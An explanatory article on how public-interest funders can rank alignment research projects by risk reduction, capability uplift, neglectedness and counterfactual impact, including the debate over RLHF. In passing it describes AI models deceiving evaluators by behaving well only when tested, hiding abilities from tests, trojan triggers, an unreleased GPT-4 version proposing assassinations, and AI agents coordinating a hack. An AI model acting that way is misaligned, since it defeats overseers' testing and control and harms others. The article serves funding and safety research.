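# How to prioritise alignment research funding by risk reduction, capability uplift, neglectedness and downside risk

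## What a public-interest funder is choosing between

Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems act as intended, or to detect when they do not. AI companies do a good deal of it. Government bodies, international organisations and charitable foundations also fund this research, but their money is limited, so they have to decide which projects to support first. One way is to compare how much a project would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe with how much it would improve or speed up AI in general.

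Suppose a government agency can fund only one of two proposals. One team wants to make chatbots better at following instructions. It will collect several thousand requests that current models handle badly, pay people to compare different answers to each, and train a model to produce the answers people prefer. The other team wants to build test cases of deceptive behaviour. It will train small models to deceive, for example by behaving well only when they recognise a test, and then check which methods detect the deception.

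The instruction-following team would be joining a crowded field. Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety work every year, estimates that more than 500 full-time staff at AI companies already adjust models by optimising their outputs, with funding from most of the industry. Research on deceptive behaviour also gets some company money, along with support from universities and nonprofit programmes. However, critics call its scenarios "artificial and contrived", and a method that catches a model deliberately made deceptive in the laboratory may miss one that becomes deceptive on its own.

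### What alignment research changes

A funder needs a few terms to compare its options. Most of the definitions here follow *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on how governments and foundations should support alignment.

*Alignment* is the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. If a bank wants its chatbot to keep account details private, and the chatbot does so even when a customer pleads, it is aligned in that respect. The developer's intentions usually overlap with the user's.

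*Large-scale risk* is the chance of catastrophic harm from AI accidents or misuse. An accident happens when a system causes harm that nobody intended. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a case well short of catastrophe, in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Misuse happens when a person uses a system to cause harm, for example by asking a chatbot how to build a biological weapon. Better alignment with the developer lowers both risks, because the system is less likely to pursue goals nobody wanted and more likely to refuse harmful requests. It does not protect against a developer with bad intentions.

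*Usefulness* is how much value a system gives its developer and users. For example, a company's internal chatbot becomes more useful when it answers staff questions more helpfully. *Capability* is what a system can do. A more capable system performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well across a wider set. A model that can write and debug a whole program is more capable than one that can only correct single lines.

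The same technique often both reduces risk and increases usefulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers that earn high ratings. Developers have used it to improve summaries and to make models refuse more harmful requests. But it can also make a model more useful without making it safer, as in a case Guest and colleagues describe. OpenAI trained GPT-4 first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. Nathan Labenz, who tested the version in between, reported that it did its best to satisfy any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it proposed assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI never planned to release that version. If it had, the training up to that point would have made the model more useful and misuse more likely.

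### Who pays, and how much

A *public-interest funder* is a government body, international organisation or foundation that funds research to benefit society rather than to make a profit. Government examples include the US National Science Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

Foundations provide most of the publicly reported money. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in late summer 2026 expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Those sums cover technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people and organisations into the field), so they overstate funding for alignment research itself. One grant that is clearly for alignment is the $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by the researcher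 Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of that is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. A year earlier, when he was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in a UK government press release.

For the other foundations and funds, the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, collects public statements and fills the gaps with estimates.

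| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026, $ million | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | over 1,000 | Coefficient Giving's own projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Estimate from growth in the total on its website |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from its announcements |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its own stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Midpoint of its announced range |
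| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot Impact | 6 | 30 | Figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Sum | about 490 | about 1,800 | |

The total is approximate. Some dollars are counted twice because one funder may give through another, and "AI safety" includes much besides alignment. The clearest example of that breadth is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba reported that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across biological security, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, but gave no separate figure for model safety. Still, foundation money for AI safety clearly grew, more than tripling in a year.

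Government money is harder to separate from other funding. The British government's AI Security Institute launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports a later total of £27 million, or about $36 million. Canadian and Australian government bodies had joined, along with foundations and companies, including OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. Governments therefore supplied at most about £21 million, and probably less. The institute separately employs more than 100 technical staff at public expense. *The Alignment Project*, also published by the institute, describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

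Alignment spending is hardest to estimate for AI companies. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety, but it gives no figure. Across all their work, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, and OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for the year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A crude estimate for alignment uses the 500 staff in Arb Research's review. Assuming each costs an employer $1 million a year in pay and computing, the companies would spend $500 million a year, about as much as all the foundations in the table gave to AI safety in 2025.

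Much of that $500 million would go to work that also improves the product, and whether it counts as safety spending depends on the definition. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly counted the people focused on safety and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson described the investment in their jobs as a rounding error compared with the money for making systems more powerful.

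Foundations may soon have far more to give. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. His projection, from early September 2026, covers all charitable causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI both completing the stock market listings they were then planning.

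### The rule

Guest and colleagues recommend that public-interest funders favour the alignment work with the highest ratio of reduction in large-scale risk to increase in usefulness, though they do not tell funders to refuse everything else. Their main reason is that companies are more likely to neglect such work, and a lesser one is that it may do less harm. A funder that follows this advice funds the highest-ratio work first, so the ratio of its next best option will probably fall as it spends more.

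By this rule the agency would lean towards the deception test cases. Guest and colleagues list such work, under the name "model organisms of misalignment", among the efforts that may have a high ratio. The name comes from biology, where researchers study a disease in mice or flies before they meet it in patients. The list also includes research on AI systems that avoid seeking power, on honesty, and on detecting when a system behaves in a novel way. It is tentative, and some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with it. Honesty research, for example, is open to dispute because a proposal might use "honest AI" for a method that stops a model from deceiving its overseers, which reduces risk, or for one that makes it answer everyday questions more accurately, which mostly improves the product.

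The denominator of this ratio is usefulness. Many later discussions use capability instead, as do Guest and colleagues when they discuss harm and argue that society should want safeguards to progress quickly relative to AI capabilities. Usefulness and capability often rise together, but they are different. Giving a chatbot a more agreeable tone makes it more useful to the people who talk to it but hardly speeds up the next generation of AI. A cheaper way to train large models may bring a more powerful system forward by weeks, even though it does nothing for today's users.

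Each denominator suits a different worry. Usefulness is a good guide to what companies will pay for, and so to whether a grant is needed at all. For the harm a grant might do, capability is the better measure, because more useful AI is mostly a benefit to the public and the danger comes from powerful systems arriving before the safeguards are ready. The calculations from here on use capability, with three definitions:

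- *Risk reduction* is how much a project lowers the probability of catastrophe, in points of one in a million.
- *Capability uplift* is how much sooner the project makes more capable AI systems arrive, in hours.
- The *risk-to-capability ratio* is risk reduction divided by capability uplift.

As an example with invented numbers, a project might lower the probability of catastrophe by 12 in a million and bring more capable systems forward by 4 hours. Its ratio of risk reduction to acceleration would be 3 in a million per hour.

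The idea behind the ratio is older than the current AI industry. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. He argued that even if people cannot stop a technology permanently, they may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

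### Marginal and counterfactual effects

A ratio describes a project. A funder also needs to know what its own money changes, and two further ideas deal with that.

The *marginal project* is the next one a funder would support with additional money. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is an example. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, invited 101 teams to submit full proposals, and chose 60. OpenAI said its £5.6 million let the fund support more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted, without creating a new programme or changing the selection process. The 60 projects received £27 million, about £450,000 each, so OpenAI's money paid for roughly twelve of them. If the institute funded proposals in order of merit, those twelve were the ones nearest the cut-off. The value of OpenAI's grant is the value of those twelve, because the best proposals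 would have been funded without it.

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened otherwise. The *counterfactual share* of a project is the part of its effect that would not have happened without the grant. Suppose the agency pays for the instruction-following proposal and the method works, but an AI company would have found the same method three months later. However good the method is, the grant only brought it into use three months earlier. The same discount applies to any harm. If the company's discovery would have sped up AI just as much, the agency is responsible only for making that speed-up happen three months earlier.

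The deception proposal deserves the same scrutiny. Companies have less reason to build such test cases for their products, so a grant is less likely to duplicate their work. But another foundation might fund the proposal if the agency doesn't. Coefficient Giving alone is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, so the agency should ask whether the team has applied elsewhere. It should also ask how many similar test cases other groups have already built, because researchers may learn much less from the twentieth than from the first.

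## Estimating how much a project reduces risk

To compare its two proposals by ratio, the agency needs to estimate how much each would lower the probability of catastrophe. Nobody can measure this directly, but a funder can split the question into smaller ones and guess the answer to each.

### A chain of four guesses

A project lowers risk only if there is a risk, the research produces a method that works, AI developers use the method, and the method prevents some catastrophes. Putting a number on each of these four factors and multiplying them gives an estimate of the risk reduction. The example below uses invented numbers for a project on detecting deceptive AI.

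| Link | Question | Invented estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | How likely is an AI catastrophe without the project? | 10% |
| Success | How likely is the research to produce a working method? | 10% |
| Adoption | If it works, how likely are developers to use it? | 30% |
| Share removed | If they use it, how much of the risk goes away? | 1% |

The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 30 in a million, which is a risk reduction of 30 points in the units defined earlier. The agency would multiply this by the counterfactual share to find what its grant achieves.

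Experts disagree most visibly about the baseline risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, cited some estimates in the single digits for the next century. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works through scenarios in which developing AI at full speed has a 75% or a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) places the AI researcher Yann LeCun at the very bottom of the range among experts.

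Even a disagreement this large may not change a decision. In Gan's model, an AI company wants more computing power for safety research and can take it from paying customers or from research on more capable models. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in the other. The drop is more than twice as large in the riskier scenario, but the same condition determines which source is cheaper in both.

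Similarly, the baseline doesn't affect the agency's comparison if both proposals address the same risk. Lowering it from 10% to 1% cuts one project from 30 points to 3 and its rival from 10 points to 1, so the first still scores three times as high. The baseline does matter when the agency compares projects that address different risks, such as AI research and flood defences, or a project on accidents and one on misuse.

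Adoption gets less attention than the baseline, though good research often goes unused. For example, adversarial training makes a model harder to fool by training it on inputs altered to fool it. But Hendrycks and Mazeika noted that most deployed image classifiers were trained without it because it lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs and made training slower and more complicated. More recently, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) stated that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

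### How far off the answer could be

If each of the four guesses could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 points (30 ÷ 81, if all four are too high) to 2,430 points (30 × 81, if all four are too low). The top of that range is more than 6,500 times the bottom.

The agency would reach either end only if all four guesses were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each guess has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three, the product has about a 90% chance of being within a factor of nine. The range is then roughly 3 to 270 points, which is still wide.

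Errors are often related, however, and simply multiplying the estimates can then mislead. For example, there might be two equally likely futures, again with invented numbers. In one, AI companies are careful, the risk is 2%, and they have a 50% chance of adopting the method. In the other, they are careless, the risk is 18%, and the chance of adoption is 10%. The averages are still 10% and 30%, as in the table. But most of the risk is in the careless future, where companies would probably ignore the method, so the project is worth 14 points instead of 30. The agency should therefore estimate the chance of adoption in situations where a catastrophe is likely, rather than the overall chance.

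An estimate this rough can still help the agency decide which guess to investigate. Suppose engineers at two AI companies say by phone that they would never run a detection method that doubles the cost of every answer. The agency might then cut its adoption estimate from 30% to 3%, which would lower the project's score from 30 points to 3, a bigger change than most expert reviews of the science could produce.

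The agency can also run the calculation backwards. If another proposal is worth 300 points, the detection project would have to remove 10% of all AI risk to match it, with the other three links unchanged. That is a lot to expect from one method. The comparison is useful even though nobody knows whether the right figure is 0.5% or 2%.

### Naming the failure

The share of risk removed is the easiest link for an applicant to leave vague. "This will make AI safer" gives a reviewer nothing to check. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a more specific vocabulary, which they take from the engineering of dangerous systems such as chemical plants:

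risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

In the formula risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, the hazard is the source of danger, exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how badly that contact harms them. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous substances, exposure by building its plant far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The multiplication signs only show that the three factors interact, and the formula is not meant for arithmetic.

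Hendrycks and Mazeika sort AI safety research the same way. Alignment work reduces the hazard by making the system itself less dangerous. Monitoring reduces exposure by helping people notice a problem before it reaches them, and robustness research reduces vulnerability to attacks and unusual situations. A fourth group, which includes better computer security, can reduce all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika also describe a version of the formula that divides by the ability to cope afterwards. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, that ability might be zero, so prevention would matter far more than it does for a chemical leak.

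The deception team could say that its work reduces exposure, because its test cases would help developers find methods that catch a deceptive model before release. The instruction-following team would have to explain which danger shrinks when a chatbot gets better at formatting a table as the user asked. It might answer, for example, that the same training makes models obey safety instructions more reliably.

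Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the *X-risk sheet* to draw out such answers. It is a form with 15 questions that researchers answer about their own work. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential.) Several questions closely match links in the chain. Researchers name the failures that their work directly affects and describe a future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They tick one box if nobody has demonstrated the results on leading models, and another if the method trades off strongly against capability or economic value, which would make companies reluctant to adopt it. Six more questions cover ways the project might speed up AI in general.

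Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in example sheets for five published papers, including two they had co-written. On the sheet for adversarial training, they ticked the box for competitive pressure, for the reasons given above. On the sheet for one of their own papers, about training models to flag unusual inputs, they wrote that such detectors could help entrench totalitarian regimes, though they thought the benefits outweighed this risk. The sheet produces no score, and the agency would need an outside reviewer to check it because grant applicants have more reason to leave out such admissions.

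Hendrycks and Mazeika warn funders and reviewers against demanding too simple a causal account. Accidents in complex systems usually have many interacting causes, and some of the most valuable work affects those causes indirectly, for example by making a safety feature cheaper or by changing how seriously engineers take warnings. The form therefore has a separate question about "diffuse effects". The four-link chain is weak here because it can miss such effects. A good public test of deceptive behaviour might draw a hundred researchers to the problem without any company adopting it, and an agency that looked only for adoption would score it at zero.

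### Asking experts

A funder can also ask experts. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, rating about five areas each. Roughly half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at nonprofits. Only one listed a government body as their main employer.

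The experts rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The *importance* statement was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The *tractability* statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, including everything under fairness, privacy and ethics, and ranked the remaining 76.

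| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
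| 22 | Studying misalignment in simplified "model organisms" | 4.07 | 3.86 | 15.70 | 14 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 69 | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |
| 76 | Theory of how training finds its solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Work on testing, detecting or monitoring harm took nine of the top fifteen places. General theory about how machine learning works came last. Some security work, such as controlling who can access a model and how, scored very high on importance but low on tractability. The experts were judging what $10 million could do, so the low tractability scores don't rule out this work for a foundation with hundreds of millions to spend.

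The ranking is fragile near the top. Only three people rated the importance of the first-placed area, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 2, the area would have fallen to joint eighth. A project's rank also depends on how it is labelled. The agency's deception proposal could count as a test for deception, which came third, or as a model organism, which came twenty-second.

Disagreement also varied by area. Sixteen people rated work on uncovering hidden abilities in models, more than rated any other area, and their scores were close together. Twelve rated attempts to build AI systems with provable safety guarantees, and they were deeply split. The variance of their importance ratings was 2.63, so many of the ratings must have been near the two ends of the scale. The mildly favourable average of 3.92 hides this disagreement, which is worth a funder's attention.

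The importance score combines two factors in the chain, the baseline and the share of risk removed, and tractability roughly stands in for success. Adoption is missing because the importance statement assumed that someone implements the solutions. The scores also measure how strongly people agree with a sentence, so a promise score of 20 does not mean twice the risk reduction of a score of 10. Many respondents were probably judging their own specialism, because O'Brien and colleagues recruited many of them through papers those respondents had written, and respondents then chose which categories to rate. The survey is therefore better for finding areas to look into than for ranking proposals.

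The *Singapore Consensus* came out of a conference rather than a questionnaire. A team led by Casper, Mindermann and a colleague drafted a synthesis of existing reports on AI safety. They sent it to a steering committee and to everyone attending a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff from AI companies and government institutes. After several rounds of comments, the team published the points that had broad agreement.

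The result is an unscored, unranked list of priorities. It divides research into four groups: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and *societal resilience*, or preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. Societal resilience became a separate heading in 2026 because incidents had grown. Casper and Mindermann call three priorities critical in light of the past year: dealing with rising misuse, making openly downloadable models safer, and finding ways to test and control models that resist oversight.

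Both exercises favour better tests for dangerous abilities and closer monitoring of AI agents. Their agreement is some evidence for these priorities because their methods were so different, though they drew on overlapping communities. Their differences are often due to scope. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a priority in the *Singapore Consensus*, but it could not have appeared in the survey, which covered only work on AI models and their immediate surroundings. The survey also closed more than a year earlier.

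An unusual idea that half the contributors love and half dismiss tends to drop out of a consensus text, whereas in a survey it shows up as a wide spread of scores. However, the *Singapore Consensus* sometimes identifies which link is weak. For example, Casper and Mindermann describe the science of removing child sexual abuse material from training data as comparatively mature and adoption as one of the main obstacles, so a research grant would do little there.

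### A model with the guesses written down

Funders can go further and put every assumption into a formula. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, commissioned a set of published models to compare ways of drawing researchers into AI safety. Their unit is the *quality-adjusted research year*, which is one year of work by an average research scientist on a standard safety topic. Work counts for more if the researcher is more able or senior, or if the topic is more relevant to safety.

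In a simplified example, a $100,000 event leads 100 researchers to each move 1% of their work to a relevant topic for 60 years. Each contributes 0.6 research years, so the event produces 60 research years, or 600 per million dollars. The full models add inputs such as how many people will attend, how productive they will be at each age and how likely they are to leave the field. They also count research as 20% less valuable for each year it lies in the future.

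On those assumptions, a prize competition for detecting hidden behaviour in AI models produced 390 quality-adjusted years per million dollars, and a conference workshop produced 3,300. A $5,200 social event at the same conference produced the most, at 29,000. Paying a talented scientist to work on hidden behaviour for a year produced 170.

The result for the social event depends on a tiny assumed change across several hundred guests. One reader who checked the code calculated that each guest would have to contribute about half an extra research year because of the event. That figure is surprising, as the reader noted, but anyone can trace it to the assumption in the code. The modellers did not conclude that the Center should hold only social events, partly because such events cannot absorb much money.

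The estimates are most sensitive to how relevant each topic is to safety. The modellers rated research on hidden behaviour as 10 times as relevant as the standard topic, and research on stopping AI systems from seeking power as 100 times as relevant. A hypothetical prize for research on power-seeking, with slightly less award money, scored 9,900 per million dollars, compared with 390 for the prize on hidden behaviour. The modellers acknowledged that two plausible views about relevance could give results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. By contrast, the adjustments for discounting, productivity and leaving the field reduced the estimates for the competition, workshop and social event by a factor of about 14 each and didn't change their order.

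Another limitation is that the models estimate only how much research a programme causes. A funder would still have to decide how many percentage points of risk a year of research removes.

### Whether such numbers can rank anything

An obvious objection to these estimates is that the inputs would be invented, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would "radically change the results". A contributor raised this objection in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a September 2025 online discussion named after a charity evaluator known for careful cost estimates. The same contributor still thought that people underrate this kind of estimate and should put more of their beliefs into numbers.

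The best reason to use numbers is that a funder who avoids them still makes the same guesses. If the agency funds the deception team because the work "seems more important", it has decided that success, adoption and the share of risk removed are together higher for that team than for its rival. But it has not recorded which of the three it was relying on, so nobody can challenge the weak one.

That reply shows that numbers are no worse than intuition, but they could still be too noisy to rank projects. If two projects share a baseline, and the errors in their other links are independent and of the size assumed earlier, a project that looks three times better than the other has about a 75% chance of really being better. If it looks ten times better, the chance is about 92%. So the agency can use the estimates to reject proposals that are far behind, but it should treat scores of 30 and 25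 points as a tie.

These percentages are reliable only if the chain has the right links and nobody biases the inputs. Applicants who know the formula will learn to claim favourable figures, such as "30% adoption", and if the model leaves out an indirect benefit, its error range will not cover the resulting error. The agency should make its own estimates and check the inputs before acting on a surprising result.

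Some people who have done this work doubt that it is worth the effort. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuno Sempere (2026) published an old review of ways to decide how much to pay for a given reduction in risk, and added that producing it today would take a "youthful innocence" since lost, given the peculiarities of funding institutions. His complaint is about whether funders use the numbers, and an agency can address it with little effort by keeping the estimate to one page and settling in advance which decisions it could change.

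### Will it work on stronger models?

Researchers can test a method only on the models they have, but the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe will probably be more capable. An estimate of the method's chance of success therefore combines two guesses. For example, a 10% chance of success might mean a 40% chance that the method works on today's models and, if it does, a 25% chance that it keeps working on later ones.

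Some methods may carry over to future systems, because today's most capable models all rely on deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, and their successors may well do the same. One of the example X-risk sheets covers a technique for finding *trojans*, hidden behaviours that appear only when a model's input contains a secret trigger. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that this research could prove irrelevant if hidden behaviour in advanced AI is very different from the kind researchers plant today, but they see at least some chance that it will transfer. They also argue for starting early, citing a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

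Deception is a harder case because a stronger model may differ in a way that defeats the test. Casper and Mindermann report that some models now show *evaluation awareness*, meaning they can detect when they are being tested. Such a model might hide a dangerous ability during a test. A detector that catches every deceptive small model could fail on a larger one that recognises the detector's questions. Methods that need a human expert to check each answer face a similar problem once the answers become too difficult or numerous to check.

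People who disagree about this can reach very different conclusions about when to spend. Under the 20% yearly discount in the Center for AI Safety's models, one year of research now is worth about six years of research eight years from now. Someone who thinks useful work has to wait for more advanced models might instead count research as 20% more valuable with each year of delay. For that person, a year of research now is worth less than three months of research eight years from now.

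The agency cannot test future models, but it can ask the deception team to try its detection methods on models of several sizes and report the trend. Suppose a method catches 95% of deceptive small models, 90% of medium ones and 70% of large ones. For the next generation, the agency should assume a detection rate below 70% rather than use the 85% average.

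## How alignment research also makes AI more capable

The other half of the ratio is capability uplift, which is how much sooner AI advances because of a project. Applicants have little reason to mention it. A team that develops a method for safety may not expect companies to build products with it, but companies have done so, most famously with a technique used to train ChatGPT.

Guest and colleagues describe four ways in which alignment research can speed up AI. It can make products more useful, which brings in money for the next model and helps people do AI research faster. Engineers can use its findings to design better models. Researchers can spend safety funding on work that mainly improves capability. And warnings about how powerful AI could become can persuade people to build it. In each case the effect may be small, because companies already spend so much on making AI more capable.

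### Useful products pay for the next model

Better alignment makes developers willing to use a system in more places. A bank that trusts its chatbot to keep account details private might let it handle transfers as well. Safety research can also remove legal obstacles. In 2023 several governments were considering rules that would require AI decisions to be explainable in some settings, and Guest and colleagues point out that better tools for looking inside models would help companies comply.

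A more useful product earns more, and its developer can use the extra revenue to train a successor or attract investors. Competitors may also react. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and put far more effort into AI products. Researchers can also use the better system to write code or prepare training data, for example.

How much time this saves depends on how much of the product's success comes from alignment research and on how soon developers would have found another way to get the same result. People have debated both questions about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and given numerical estimates.

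### The dispute over RLHF

A newly trained language model continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, because both are common on the internet. Developers can make it more helpful by training it to imitate good answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They can go further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and choose the better one, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A modest number of human judgements can therefore guide training on far more answers than people could read. One weakness is that raters sometimes prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one.

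Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team that applied it to language models. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended that work, arguing that researchers need to try basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that more ambitious methods of supervising AI use the same components as RLHF. He thought the acceleration was small because training on good examples worked nearly as well, so RLHF mattered little for revenue, and because companies would increasingly have had their own reasons to adopt it. Christiano guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days.

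ChatGPT had come out shortly before, and by a UBS estimate it reached 100 million monthly users within two months. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of its impact. When Christiano called the $10 billion unreasonable, Habryka checked it with a rough calculation. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and guessed that investment varies by about 50% from year to year and that half of this variation depends on which products succeed. The variation due to products would then be $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that, which Habryka thought plausible for by far the biggest AI product in years.

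Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about how much sooner the extra money would bring advanced AI. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Habryka's guess was higher because he expected this money to speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI investment, and because ChatGPT might have intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

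| Whose estimate | What sped up AI | Time saved | In hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His work on RLHF and early language models | A few days | About 100 |
| Christiano | Release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 170–670 |
| Habryka | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1,340–2,690 |
| Half of Habryka's figure | RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT | 4–8 weeks | 670–1,340 |

The highest figure for RLHF is about 13 times the lowest, although Christiano's figure covers one person's work and Habryka's covers the whole technique. Capability uplift seems about as hard to estimate as risk reduction.

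Much of the disagreement is about whether supervised fine-tuning would have produced an equally popular chatbot. Two OpenAI models allow a rough test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that people had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference, and he attributed ChatGPT's popularity largely to its easy public access and to how little most people knew about earlier progress. Another participant in the discussion had got poor results from the older model in several small Turing tests, and found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

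Habryka's evidence was Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Sydney showed what a chatbot was like without RLHF, and Habryka called it "economically unviable". Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, agrees with Habryka in *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research at AI companies. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." He also cites an OpenAI result in which raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times as large. This result counts directly against Christiano only if the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning, as Ngo believes it had. Still, the evidence as a whole suggests RLHF made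 chatbots considerably better products.

The other question is whether someone else would have done the same work. Christiano thought so, because he believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and that Schulman would have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if people had argued forcefully that it would help commercialise AI. According to Ngo, the other groups closest to building such a chatbot also described their work as alignment. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, presented its first assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

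The answer therefore depends on who is deciding. If one team had dropped RLHF in 2019, another might have taken it up soon afterwards, so the first team's capability uplift was small. If every safety-minded researcher had dropped it, the delay could have been much longer. An agency that funds a single project can reason about a single team. But Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the foundation money listed earlier for 2026, and its choices affect many teams at once, so it should count the longer delay.

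One critic argued to Christiano that the research on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has its own effects, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply is reasonable, provided the funder adjusts both the benefits and the harms for what would have happened anyway.

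Christiano did admit one miscalculation, which reduces the benefit of the RLHF work. He had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models roughly 100 times larger. He found it a compelling objection that researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches that worked at a smaller scale.

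Whether a few weeks matter depends on how harmful acceleration is. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe should demand far stronger evidence than usual before speeding up AI.

### Findings that carry over to model design

Interpretability researchers examine the inside of a trained model to work out how it produces its answers. They hope to detect, for example, a model that is deceiving its users. But people who understand why a model does well at a task may also see how to build a better one.

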